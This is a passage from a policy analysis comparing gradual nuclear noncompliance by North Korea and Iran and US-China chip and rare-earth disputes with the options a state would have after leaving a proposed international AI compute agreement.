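North Korea got far more in 1994, but it took much greater risks. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal a day before the notice expired, after the United States had agreed to talks and offered assurances against the use of force. In May 1994 it began unloading the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select and measure the fuel rods as they came out. The United States sought UN sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme, which led to the Agreed Framework that October.

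The steps very likely helped win concessions. Before the withdrawal notice, the United States had held only one high-level meeting with North Korea and offered it no energy aid. Afterwards it arranged eight years of fuel oil deliveries, although the consortium never finished the two reactors.

Volpe (2024), in *Playing With Proliferation*, attributes the success to timing, since North Korea could already make plutonium but had not yet separated large quantities. The fuel rods were an ideal bargaining chip because North Korea could promise to leave them in the pond.

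But North Korea unloaded the whole reactor within weeks, so this was not a slow restart, and no earlier arms agreement with the United States had collapsed. The unloading was also partly irreversible, because once workers had mixed up the rods, inspectors could no longer use them to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made in earlier years. The case supports the idea that a state can trade nuclear restraint for aid, but it is weaker evidence that going slowly helps.

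### Talks without payment after 2002

When North Korea reopened Yongbyon, it asked for a non-aggression treaty. It met American and Chinese officials in Beijing in April 2003, and South Korea, Japan and Russia joined them when the six-party talks began in August. The United States had insisted on including the neighbours, while North Korea wanted to deal with the Americans alone. In October Bush offered a written security assurance from several countries but ruled out a treaty.

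North Korea then lost more than it gained. The consortium suspended work on the two reactors at the end of 2003 and cancelled them in 2006. Fuel oil shipments resumed only in July 2007, under a new agreement to shut Yongbyon down. By then North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, so the oil can't be attributed to the restart alone. China offered economic aid in late 2003 while trying to arrange another round of talks, which suggests that North Korea could gain a little by agreeing to attend.

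It is hard to say how much the fast pace hurt North Korea's bargaining position. The Bush administration entered office doubting the Agreed Framework and might have refused to make concessions in response to a slow restart too. But once North Korea had reprocessed its stored fuel, a freeze like the one in 1994 was worth much less to the Americans.

### Europe could not deliver what Iran wanted

In 2019 Iran demanded that the Europeans restore its oil sales and banking links, but they had little power to do so while companies feared American penalties. Their main offer was INSTEX, a trading company that Britain, France and Germany had unveiled on 31 January, more than three months before Iran's first step.

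INSTEX was meant to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. A European company that sold medicine to Iran would collect its payment from another European company that had bought Iranian goods. A partner institution in Tehran would match Iranian buyers and sellers in the same way.

On 28 June, nine days before Rouhani's deadline, the three governments announced that INSTEX was operational. His ultimatum may well have hurried them. But no transaction had gone through by January 2020, according to Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Four* (2020). A senior French official mainly blamed Iran's difficulty in generating credit. INSTEX depended on Europeans owing money for Iranian goods, and Iranian exports to Europe had fallen by 94 percent in the first eight months of 2019. The US Treasury had also warned INSTEX's president that the company could lose access to the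 American financial system.

INSTEX completed its first sale, of medical goods, in March 2020, during Iran's coronavirus outbreak. Its owners closed it in 2023 without completing a second. Europe had set it up before Iran broke any limits, so Iran's steps can at most have sped it up.

Iran might have done better with a smaller demand. In May 2019, ECFR's *60 days to save the JCPOA* suggested that Europe could let Iran bring home its own money from European banks, which had reportedly blocked the transfers under American pressure. Europe would still have had to stand up to the United States, but this would have been easier than replacing the oil market.

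### The French proposal

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, tried to involve the United States. In the late summer of 2019 France proposed that Iran return to full compliance in exchange for a credit line, reportedly worth $15 billion, which it would repay with future oil sales. Crisis Group cites an estimate that Iran earned $67 billion from oil exports in 2018, so the credit would have replaced less than three months of that income. It also depended on American waivers, which the Trump administration refused. Iran took its third step in early September.

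Macron came closer later that month at the UN General Assembly. According to Brookings, he was reportedly near a deal in which Iran would return to compliance, the United States would roll back many of its sanctions, and the two would start wider negotiations. Trump wanted to speak with Rouhani before granting the sanctions relief, but Rouhani wanted the relief first, and neither gave way.

Iran's steps probably helped produce this offer, since a year of full compliance had brought nothing like it. The attacks on tankers and Saudi oil facilities probably helped too, because they had made war look possible. Iran could have accepted Trump's order of events and risked getting a photo opportunity without sanctions relief. It had some reason to want the relief first, since Trump had already left one agreement.

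Some in Tehran thought a larger shock would have worked better. A senior Iranian official told Crisis Group that hardliners had wanted the first step to be enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow. Nobody can know whether this would have frightened Trump into making an offer or the Europeans into restoring UN sanctions. Iran did enrich to 20 percent there in January 2021, but Trump left office two weeks later.

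### The talks of 2021 and 2022

Indirect talks between Iran and the United States started in April 2021. Joe Biden had promised during his campaign to rejoin the deal if Iran complied, so he would almost certainly have negotiated even without Iran's move to 20 percent enrichment. Iran's steps may have influenced the terms of the talks more than whether they happened. In 2019, ECFR suggested that Iran was building leverage so it could return to the original deal without offering more.

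The talks aimed to restore the 2015 bargain. According to Erästö, in *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme*, the two sides seemed close to agreement in August 2022. Iran then made further demands. It reportedly wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of past nuclear activities and open no more on the subject. Later that year, Iran's violent suppression of protests and its military cooperation with Russia made a deal politically harder for the West.

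Iran therefore spent about 16 months in talks while building up its stock of 60 percent uranium, and got no sanctions relief. It may have held out for more than the other side could give because its programme was growing. It may also have feared that the investigation would lead to renewed pressure after a deal. Neither motive is a reason to think that a little more enrichment would have produced a deal.

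### Paying Iran to slow down in 2023

The United States and Iran reached a more modest understanding in June 2023, after indirect talks in Oman. Neither government published its terms. Erästö reports that Iran was to release detained Americans, cooperate more with the IAEA and not enrich uranium above 60 percent. It was also to stop its allied militias from attacking American contractors in Iraq and Syria, and not sell missiles to Russia. The United States was to release frozen Iranian money for humanitarian purposes, and not impose further sanctions, seek new censure resolutions or seize foreign tankers carrying Iranian oil.

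Both sides carried out part of this. In June the United States issued a waiver that let Iraq pay Iran a $2.7 billion debt. Iran cut its output of uranium enriched to 60 percent from about nine kilograms a month to about three. In September the two countries exchanged prisoners, and $6 billion of Iranian money moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods.

Iran was selling a slower pace, since it kept all the uranium it had. Over the roughly five and a half months of reduced output, it gave up

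(9 − 3) × 5.5 ≈ 33 kilograms,

or about four-fifths of what it would need for a bomb. Its stock still grew, reaching 128 kilograms in October. The Soufan Center's *Iran Taking Steps to Avoid Crisis Over its Nuclear Program* (2023) called the slowdown modest and noted that Iran could still produce enough material for one weapon within two weeks.

The deal fell apart after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Within days the United States and Qatar agreed to block Iran's access to the $6 billion. From 17 October Iran-backed groups attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria. At the end of November Iran raised production back to about nine kilograms a month, according to CTV News' *Atomic watchdog report says Iran is increasing production of highly enriched uranium*. Dawn reported that this matched the rate in the first half of the year.

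The deal was possible because it was informal. A formal one would have gone to Congress for review and probably failed there. But the informality also made the deal easy to abandon. Iran could reverse its slowdown by running its machines harder, and a message to Qatar was enough for the United States to reverse its largest payment.

The $6 billion was tied more closely to the prisoners than to the 33 kilograms of uranium. The United States might well have released the money to free them even if Iran had never enriched above 5 percent. The nuclear programme better explains the other terms, because the United States had no reason to promise restraint at the IAEA unless it wanted nuclear concessions in return.

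Iran kept one benefit, freedom from censure by the IAEA board, for several months after the deal broke down. The United States did not seek a censure at the board meetings of November 2023 and March 2024, and discouraged the Europeans from seeking one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* cites Western diplomats as saying that Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme and escalating in the region. American officials also doubted that a resolution would achieve anything. The board censured Iran in June 2024. Iran's threats had helped deter a penalty until then, but they did not win it anything new. American restraint did not slow the programme either, since Iran sped up production just after the November meeting ended without a censure.

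In June 2026, the United States made a much larger promise, to end all sanctions. That promise came after two wars, so it is poor evidence that small steps win concessions.

### What Iran paid for its steps in 2019

The United States imposed sanctions on Iran throughout 2019. It targeted the metals industry on the day of Iran's first nuclear step, then petrochemical firms, the supreme leader, the foreign minister, the central bank and the main shipping line. These sanctions cannot all be attributed to the nuclear steps, because the United States was already trying to cut off Iran's income before Iran broke any limit, and it sanctioned the central bank within a week of the attack on Saudi oil facilities.

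The penalty for restarting Fordow is easier to identify. Thirteen days after Rouhani announced the restart, the United States ended the waiver that had allowed Russia to help convert the plant to making stable isotopes. Russia's nuclear company suspended its work there in December. Its officials blamed the risk of contamination from enrichment in the same hall, although a Russian expert told the newspaper Kommersant that the company feared American sanctions.

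On 14 January 2020 Britain, France and Germany started the JCPOA's dispute procedure. They did not restore UN sanctions in 2020, but Iran now had to worry about losing what remained of the deal's benefits. Crisis Group warned that the move could backfire by strengthening Iranian hardliners.

Going slowly did postpone this penalty. The Europeans waited more than six months after Iran first exceeded a limit, and Russia suggested in May 2019 that Iran was acting within the terms of the deal. Brookings thought that Iran's gradual approach had largely preserved the sympathy it had earned by complying for a year after the American withdrawal. That sympathy was an advantage, but Iran's crude exports still fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in April 2018 to under 0.5 million in December 2019.

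### Other states that tried to bargain

Volpe reaches a similar conclusion in his wider history. He finds a few successes against "a longer track record of failure" and concludes that Iran's limited steps after 2018 "fell flat". Even his more successful cases often ended in a compromise. In the 1960s, West Germany wanted a share of control over NATO's nuclear forces but got a permanent seat on a committee that discussed nuclear planning. In 2023, after South Korea's president mused publicly about building a bomb, the United States agreed to set up a new group for regular talks on nuclear weapons, which some South Koreans considered a consolation prize.

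How often slow restarts work therefore depends on what counts as success. West Germany and South Korea both succeeded if any new promise is enough, but if the state has to get its main demand, West Germany failed and South Korea arguably did too.

Statistical studies cover more countries but don't test slow restarts directly. The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark used data on military disputes and several kinds of bargaining to compare states that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, a capacity known as nuclear latency, with states that couldn't. They found no significant link between latency and a state's chance of becoming the target of a violent dispute. States with this capacity started more disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

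Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, however, used a different research design and found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets. Because the finding on deterrence depends on the design, neither study should settle the question for Iran.

Openness may matter more than capacity alone. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) used records of diplomatic events to study how the United States treats states with nuclear latency. They found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to those with open, laboratory-scale programmes. This fits the idea that a declared facility makes a better bargaining chip than a secret one, but it could also mean that America's friends have less to hide. Overtures also fall well short of concessions, and laboratory-scale programmes are much smaller than Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

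### The states that bargain are not typical

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments do not acquire enrichment plants at random. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 states that have had latency at some point, and all but five have also had a weapons programme. Alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity were better predictors than energy needs of which states acquired latency.

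Rivalry can by itself make latency look harmful. Suppose that 40 percent of states with a dangerous rival face sanctions, compared with 5 percent of the rest, and that latency makes no difference at all. If eight in ten latent states have such a rival but only two in ten other states do, the sanction rates will be

latent states: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

other states: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

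Latent states would seem to attract almost three times as many sanctions purely because of their rivals. Researchers can adjust for rivalries, which leave a public record, but it is much harder to adjust for how badly a leader wants a bomb or how badly other governments think he wants one.

Countries also chose to bargain in different circumstances, which makes their results harder to compare. Volpe notes that North Korea and Iran turned to this kind of diplomacy after being caught working in secret, so they started with little trust. West Germany and Japan bargained with an ally that was already protecting them. If Iran did worse than Japan, its tactics may have been to blame, or the Americans may have been unwilling to believe any promise Iran made.

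Some states may also win concessions without taking a nuclear step, so a list of restarts would omit them. Before October 2023, the Biden administration had reportedly considered supporting uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia as part of a wider deal with Israel. Saudi Arabia had no enrichment plant to use as a threat. Volpe attributes its leverage to its influence over oil prices, its arms purchases and the possibility that it would move closer to China.

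## What do the US-China disputes over chips and rare earths show?

Iran and North Korea each bargained with a much stronger country, while the United States and China are more evenly matched. An AI compute agreement would hardly work without both of them. Since May 2025 they have made a series of trade truces, accused each other of breaking them, and renewed them. In October 2025 China announced export controls in a way that looked much like calibrated noncompliance, then suspended most of them before they took effect. But Washington's longest-running complaint was that China was slow to license rare-earth exports, and China never announced the delays as a bargaining step.

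Each country supplies something that the other cannot soon replace. Manufacturers need rare earth metals for products such as the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. In *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) put China's share at more than 60 percent of mining and 90 percent of processing. American companies dominate the design of advanced chips, and two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, supply most of the software for designing them.

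### The Geneva truce

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced an additional 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Within ten days the tariffs reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. In May, negotiators in Geneva cut them to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

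The statement did not mention rare earths. The April licence requirement looks like a countermeasure because of its timing, but European companies also complained about it, so China could argue that it wasn't aimed at the United States. China kept the requirement and issued licences slowly. Carmakers' inventories ran down, and some worried that they would have to halt production, Fortune (2025) reported.

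On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, accused China of "slow rolling" its compliance, according to Ma (2025), in *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*. That week the United States restricted exports of technology for chips and jet engines, reportedly in response. China's commerce ministry said that limits on chip design software, new guidance on AI chip exports and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas "seriously violate the consensus" reached in Geneva, according to Bodeen (2025), in *China slams U.S. for ‘exacerbating the uncertainty’*.

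The American complaint had a firmer basis in the Geneva text than China's. The United States had promised only to lower tariffs and keep talking, so its technology limits broke no published commitment, though China may have expected a pause in them.

Further talks in London and Stockholm eased the dispute. China approved some rare-earth licences, and the United States relaxed its limits on chip design software. In April the United States had also blocked sales of the weaker AI chips that Nvidia and AMD made for the Chinese market. In August it let those sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. The two governments then extended the tariff truce to 10 November.

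### Escalation and a one-year pause

Exporters generally need a licence to supply American technology to foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. On 29 September 2025 the department extended these restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed organisations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This "Affiliates Rule" took effect immediately and closed a loophole through which firms such as Huawei had bought American technology using unlisted subsidiaries.

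China responded ten days later with its broadest export controls yet, covering five more rare earths, battery materials and rare-earth processing technology. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require even foreign exporters to get Chinese approval to sell certain goods made outside China, including components for chips and AI, if the goods contained traces of certain Chinese rare earths.

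China staggered the start dates of its controls. Those on technology applied immediately, while those on batteries were due to start on 8 November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Most of the rules for foreign-made goods were to follow on 1 December, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its technology controls on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 62* (2025), and also suspended the rest of the October package. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule three days later. Both countries' suspensions were for a year.

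The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China did not suspend the April licensing, which was still in force in December 2026. The United States could therefore read a late licence as a breach of the deal, while China could treat it as an ordinary paperwork delay.

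### What happened when the year ended

Both governments kept adding measures during the truce. In May 2026 the United States closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies' overseas units obtain chips. China objected but at first announced no countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reported that China retaliated in August against a series of American restrictions by tightening export controls on drones, reviewing the security of imported printers and copiers, and penalising six American entities. China left the October controls suspended.

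The two sides renewed the truce in November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027. Greer said they had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but cut this to two months because of concerns about compliance (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year it had promised but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

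China extended its suspensions of tariffs, export controls, port fees and penalties on American firms (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). The United States also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Ma (*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

A week later, on 16 November, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres with customers in China must now identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. On 24 November, after Trump and Xi had met again, China extended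 a separate suspension of its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

| Measure | Announced? | Partial? | Delay before taking effect | Later suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US block on Nvidia and AMD chips made for China, April 2025 | By the companies | Yes, certain chips | None | Sales allowed from August 2025 |
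| China's licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, licences and not a ban | None | No |
| China's slow issuing of those licences, from May 2025 | No | Yes, some approvals | None | Eased in June 2025; complaints continued into November 2026 |
| US limits on chip design software, May 2025 | Yes, but the press supplied the motive | Yes, one of several technologies | None | Eased in summer 2025 |
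| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, firms at least half-owned by listed ones | None | Yes, after six weeks |
| China's October 2025 controls | Yes | Yes, licences, but very broad | None for technology; 30 to 53 days for most others | Yes, after 29 days |
| US rule on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, licences and customer checks | None | No |

### Were these measured, reversible steps?

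Of all these measures, China's October controls come closest to being limited, announced, timed to a demand and reversible. China gave 53 days' notice of the rules for foreign-made goods, nearly as long as the 60 days Iran gave Europe in 2019, and the Busan meeting took place a month before the rules were due to take effect. The dates alone don't prove that China was leaving time to bargain, because governments also delay new regulations to let companies prepare. China also didn't publish a demand as clear as Iran's, but the demand was probably easy to guess, because the package closely followed the Affiliates Rule and the two governments suspended both at nearly the same time.

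The slow licensing is more like the creeping violations that Heinonen described, because China did not admit to it. Once a government requires licences, its officials can approve as few or as many as they choose without another public decision. Outsiders can't calculate a pace ratio because they don't know how many applications the officials could have processed. The delay might have come from a new, overworked office. In November 2026, however, Greer said that Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences, which suggests that the pace was at least partly a political choice.

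The United States can yield more easily to quiet pressure than to public pressure, as Schelling noted of private demands. China can also speed up its licensing without appearing to give in. But the United States has to guess what would satisfy China.

The United States made the clearest demand tied to a date. Greer said renewing the truce after 10 January would depend largely on whether the United States got rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". China did not specify a date or a countermeasure in its threat a few days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

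Almost all these measures were easy to reverse on paper, because a ministry can suspend a regulation with a single notice, but neither side revoked its main rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically when its suspension ended, and that it might continue to serve as a negotiating tool. Schelling's last clear chance thus becomes a deadline that both sides share. The United States and China must repeatedly decide to extend the suspensions, whereas Iran had to decide to take each new step. Changes made by companies may be harder to reverse, because a carmaker that has redesigned a motor to avoid Chinese magnets has little reason to change it again.

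### What the pressure won

China got more from the United States than Iran did after 2018. It won easier access to chip software and AI chips while keeping the April licensing of rare earth exports that had caused much of the trouble. After the Busan meeting, the United States also let Nvidia sell China one of its more advanced chips.

It is hard to say how much of this China won through its control of rare earths. Nvidia and AMD wanted the sales, and the US government was taking a share of the revenue. In April 2025, Trump had also paused his new tariffs for every country but China after American shares, bonds and the dollar fell, which showed that he would retreat when markets reacted badly. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is easier to attribute to Chinese pressure, but it only undid a step the United States had taken six weeks before, and China gave up its own new controls in exchange.

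American pressure achieved less. China approved some licences soon after the restrictions of May 2025, but the underlying problem remained. Trump and Xi made no headway on China's mineral controls when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

### Mutual vulnerability, or time to escape it?

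Natalucci and Rebucci argue that neither side went further because each could badly damage the other's economy. They compare this to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers would not attack each other because both would be ruined. They reason that if the United States had held all the leverage, China would have given way or retaliated only symbolically. If both had leverage, they would expect the two sides to escalate to a similar degree and then stand down while keeping their legal powers intact, which is what happened in 2025.

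This is a fairly weak test because the comparison came after the events. Two leaders who wanted successful summits might have behaved the same way. Trump offered some support for the theory in November 2026, when he suggested that, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But his administration issued the rule on renting chips the same day. Vulnerability may have discouraged the largest steps, but it did not prevent smaller ones.

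A less reassuring view is that each side is using the pause to end its dependence on the other. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that both are trying to do so. They cite assessments that China is probably 5 to 10 years from making its own advanced chip design software or the most advanced chipmaking machines. Building enough rare-earth processing outside China would take at least five years. A one-year truce is therefore too short for either side to end its dependence, but it gives both time to make progress.

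The two views are compatible. Dependence can explain why the governments keep renewing the truce, while their efforts to escape it give reason to doubt that they always will. The truce should be most at risk when one side is about to become self-sufficient, because the other then has to use its leverage before losing it. Using leverage also encourages the targeted country to find other suppliers, so China's control over rare earths weakens each time China uses it. By contrast, a state that applies pressure by enriching uranium adds to its stockpile as it does so.

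### An easier test than a nuclear restart

Going slowly was much safer for China and the United States than for Iran. Neither had to fear a military strike from the other over export licences, so neither can have shown restraint to avoid one. We can therefore learn little from these disputes about how either government would behave if it thought a strike was likely.

The disputes over chips and rare earths also involved withholding goods, whereas a state that restarts an enrichment plant is making something it can use. Delaying a shipment of magnets did not bring China closer to a dangerous threshold. The chip controls are a partial exception, since the United States meant them to preserve its lead in AI, but it was willing to relax some of them during a trade negotiation. For the most part, waiting another month cost companies money without giving either government a lead that the other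 could not counter. A state that expected a decisive advantage from a month's head start in AI would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

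## What could a state do step by step after leaving an AI compute agreement?

No state can leave an AI compute agreement yet, because none exists. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for defusing serious incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve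 humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these understandings limits how many chips a country may own or how large a model it may train.

Researchers have drafted agreements that would. Their terms show what a state could break and how long each breach would take.

### Two proposals that let chip production continue

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until they know how to do it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto.

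The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The ceiling is deliberately low, at about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used in training.

The draft would also require states to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep these clusters only in declared data centres that inspectors could enter. Each state would register its chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fab to the data centre. Fabs could keep producing AI chips as long as inspectors could track them, although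 the United States and China could jointly cap annual output.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a looser proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, in a scenario where the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the governments would put inspectors in chip factories, move existing chips to data centres that both could audit, and order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers. The forecasters estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips.

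Plan A would encourage countries to build more computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a Plan A co-author, argues that chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which can leak to secret projects. Extra chips would also let developers use safer training methods that waste some computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while the deal held back software progress.

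Neither proposal is close to adoption. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. The monitoring technology isn't ready either. Astral Codex Ten puts it one to two years away, and IFP, a Washington think tank, still recommends that the US government help build the first fully verifiable data centre.

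### Most fabs would already be running

Under both proposals, a state's fabs would be making AI chips when it left, so it would have nothing to restart. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it. Without a cap, a state could make more chips without breaking any rule, as long as they went where inspectors could see them.

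Extra output would also be hard to notice under Plan A. A hundredfold increase in three years is about 14 percent a month, so a state that raised its stock of chips by 10 percent would be only about three weeks ahead of schedule. Leaving an agreement like this would therefore mostly change where the chips went and what their owners did with them.

A restart like Yongbyon's would be possible only if the agreement had halted production. Forethought leans towards something like this, at least at first, with a ban on new compute and fab construction that would still let AI improve slowly through better software. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production or destroying existing chips, but decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits. They estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need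 a decade or more to rebuild them.

A fab that had merely stopped could restart much sooner, especially if staff had maintained it during the halt, as staff did with the small reactor at Yongbyon. But a fab depends on foreign suppliers for spare parts and repairs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, so the Dutch government could slow a restart without a military attack by blocking parts and repairs.

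### Six possible steps

The table assumes that the agreement resembles the draft by Scher and colleagues and that the state already has fabs and large data centres. The delays are rough estimates.

| Step | Delay before it takes effect | Who could see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving notice of withdrawal | 4 or 12 months, depending on the proposal | Everyone | Cancel the notice |
| Limiting inspections | Hours | The inspectors and their governments | Let them back in |
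| Withholding chip records | Up to 90 days | The monitoring body | Hand over the records and let inspectors count the chips |
| Raising output of AI chips | About 5 months at an existing fab, years at a new one | Fab inspectors and foreign suppliers | Cut output, scrap unfinished wafers and give up the extra chips |
| Sending chips to unmonitored sites | Days or weeks if a site is ready, 4 to 12 months if not | Fab and data-centre inspectors, and satellites if the site is large | Return every chip |
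| Exceeding the training limit | Hours to weeks | Inspectors, if they are still there | Stop the run, or delete the model |

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most alarming, but the later ones aren't slower. A state could exceed the training limit long before it made any extra chips.

### How much notice?

Finke proposed a four-month notice period so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a country that never signed the agreement. In this scenario, the country acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months, but Finke used four months because that is how long the fastest construction so far took.

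Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of them require longer notice. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. Scher and colleagues would also require a year.

Finke's reasoning is meant to protect a state that wants to leave from an outsider who is catching up. The reasoning doesn't cover how much time the remaining members need to respond to the departing state, which might already have a full data centre. Finke also assumes a high training limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier model. At the much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need only about a thousand H100s for a couple of weeks and might not have to build anything. Finke acknowledges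 that construction times could fall if the agreement restricted smaller sites, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a departing state would have to spend its year of notice shipping its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the coalition controlled, or making them permanently inoperable. A state that wanted to use its chips as leverage could hardly accept this. It would do better to stay in the agreement and suspend some of its commitments, as Iran did in 2019. The state might therefore give formal notice late or never, even though notice is the easiest step to reverse, as North Korea showed in 1993.

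### Inspectors and records

A government can bar all inspectors quickly, but it can also end monitoring in stages. Scher and colleagues list several ways to monitor a data centre, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. A state could stop the repeat runs and leave the cameras on. It could also shut inspectors out of one data centre and switch off the chips there. Outsiders could partly check that the chips were off from the site's heat and power use, so this step would be a little like leaving centrifuges idle.

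If the chips kept running, inspectors who returned later could count them but might not be able to work out what they had been used for. Electricity records would show roughly how much computing had taken place, but not whether it was used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

Withholding records is a quieter step, because a state that has just filed its register could go almost three months before missing the next deadline. It would still matter, because outsiders do not know where all the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them, although it was looking only for large sites.

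Governments with access to sales records and intelligence should do better. But even if they found the 98.5 percent of chips that Plan A forecasts, they would miss about 300,000 of today's stock. Plan A estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, equivalent to about 100,000 of today's chips. When a state handed over its records again, inspectors could tell whether the new total was complete only if they had known the earlier one.

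### Making more chips

An AI chip has several parts. A chip factory, or fab, builds the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps. Another factory makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory close together on a shared base, and technicians test the result.

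As an industry rule of thumb, an advanced wafer spends three to five months in the fab, and packaging and testing take another month or two. HBM takes about six months from blank wafer to finished stack, but its makers can make it in parallel. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, so a government could rush a small batch through, but not every batch at once.

These delays would give the other parties a long warning. Suppose a state makes 50,000 AI chips a month, and each chip takes five months to make from a wafer. The state then starts enough wafers for 80,000 a month, perhaps by moving production lines from phone chips to AI chips. Fab inspectors would see the extra wafers immediately, but the first extra chips would not be finished for five months. This warning is longer than the 60 days Iran gave Europe, and the state could not shorten it much.

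The same delay makes this step harder to stop than enrichment. If the state got its concessions after five months and went back to starting 50,000 a month, another

30,000 × 5 = 150,000

extra chips would already be in production. They would keep arriving for five more months unless workers scrapped the wafers.

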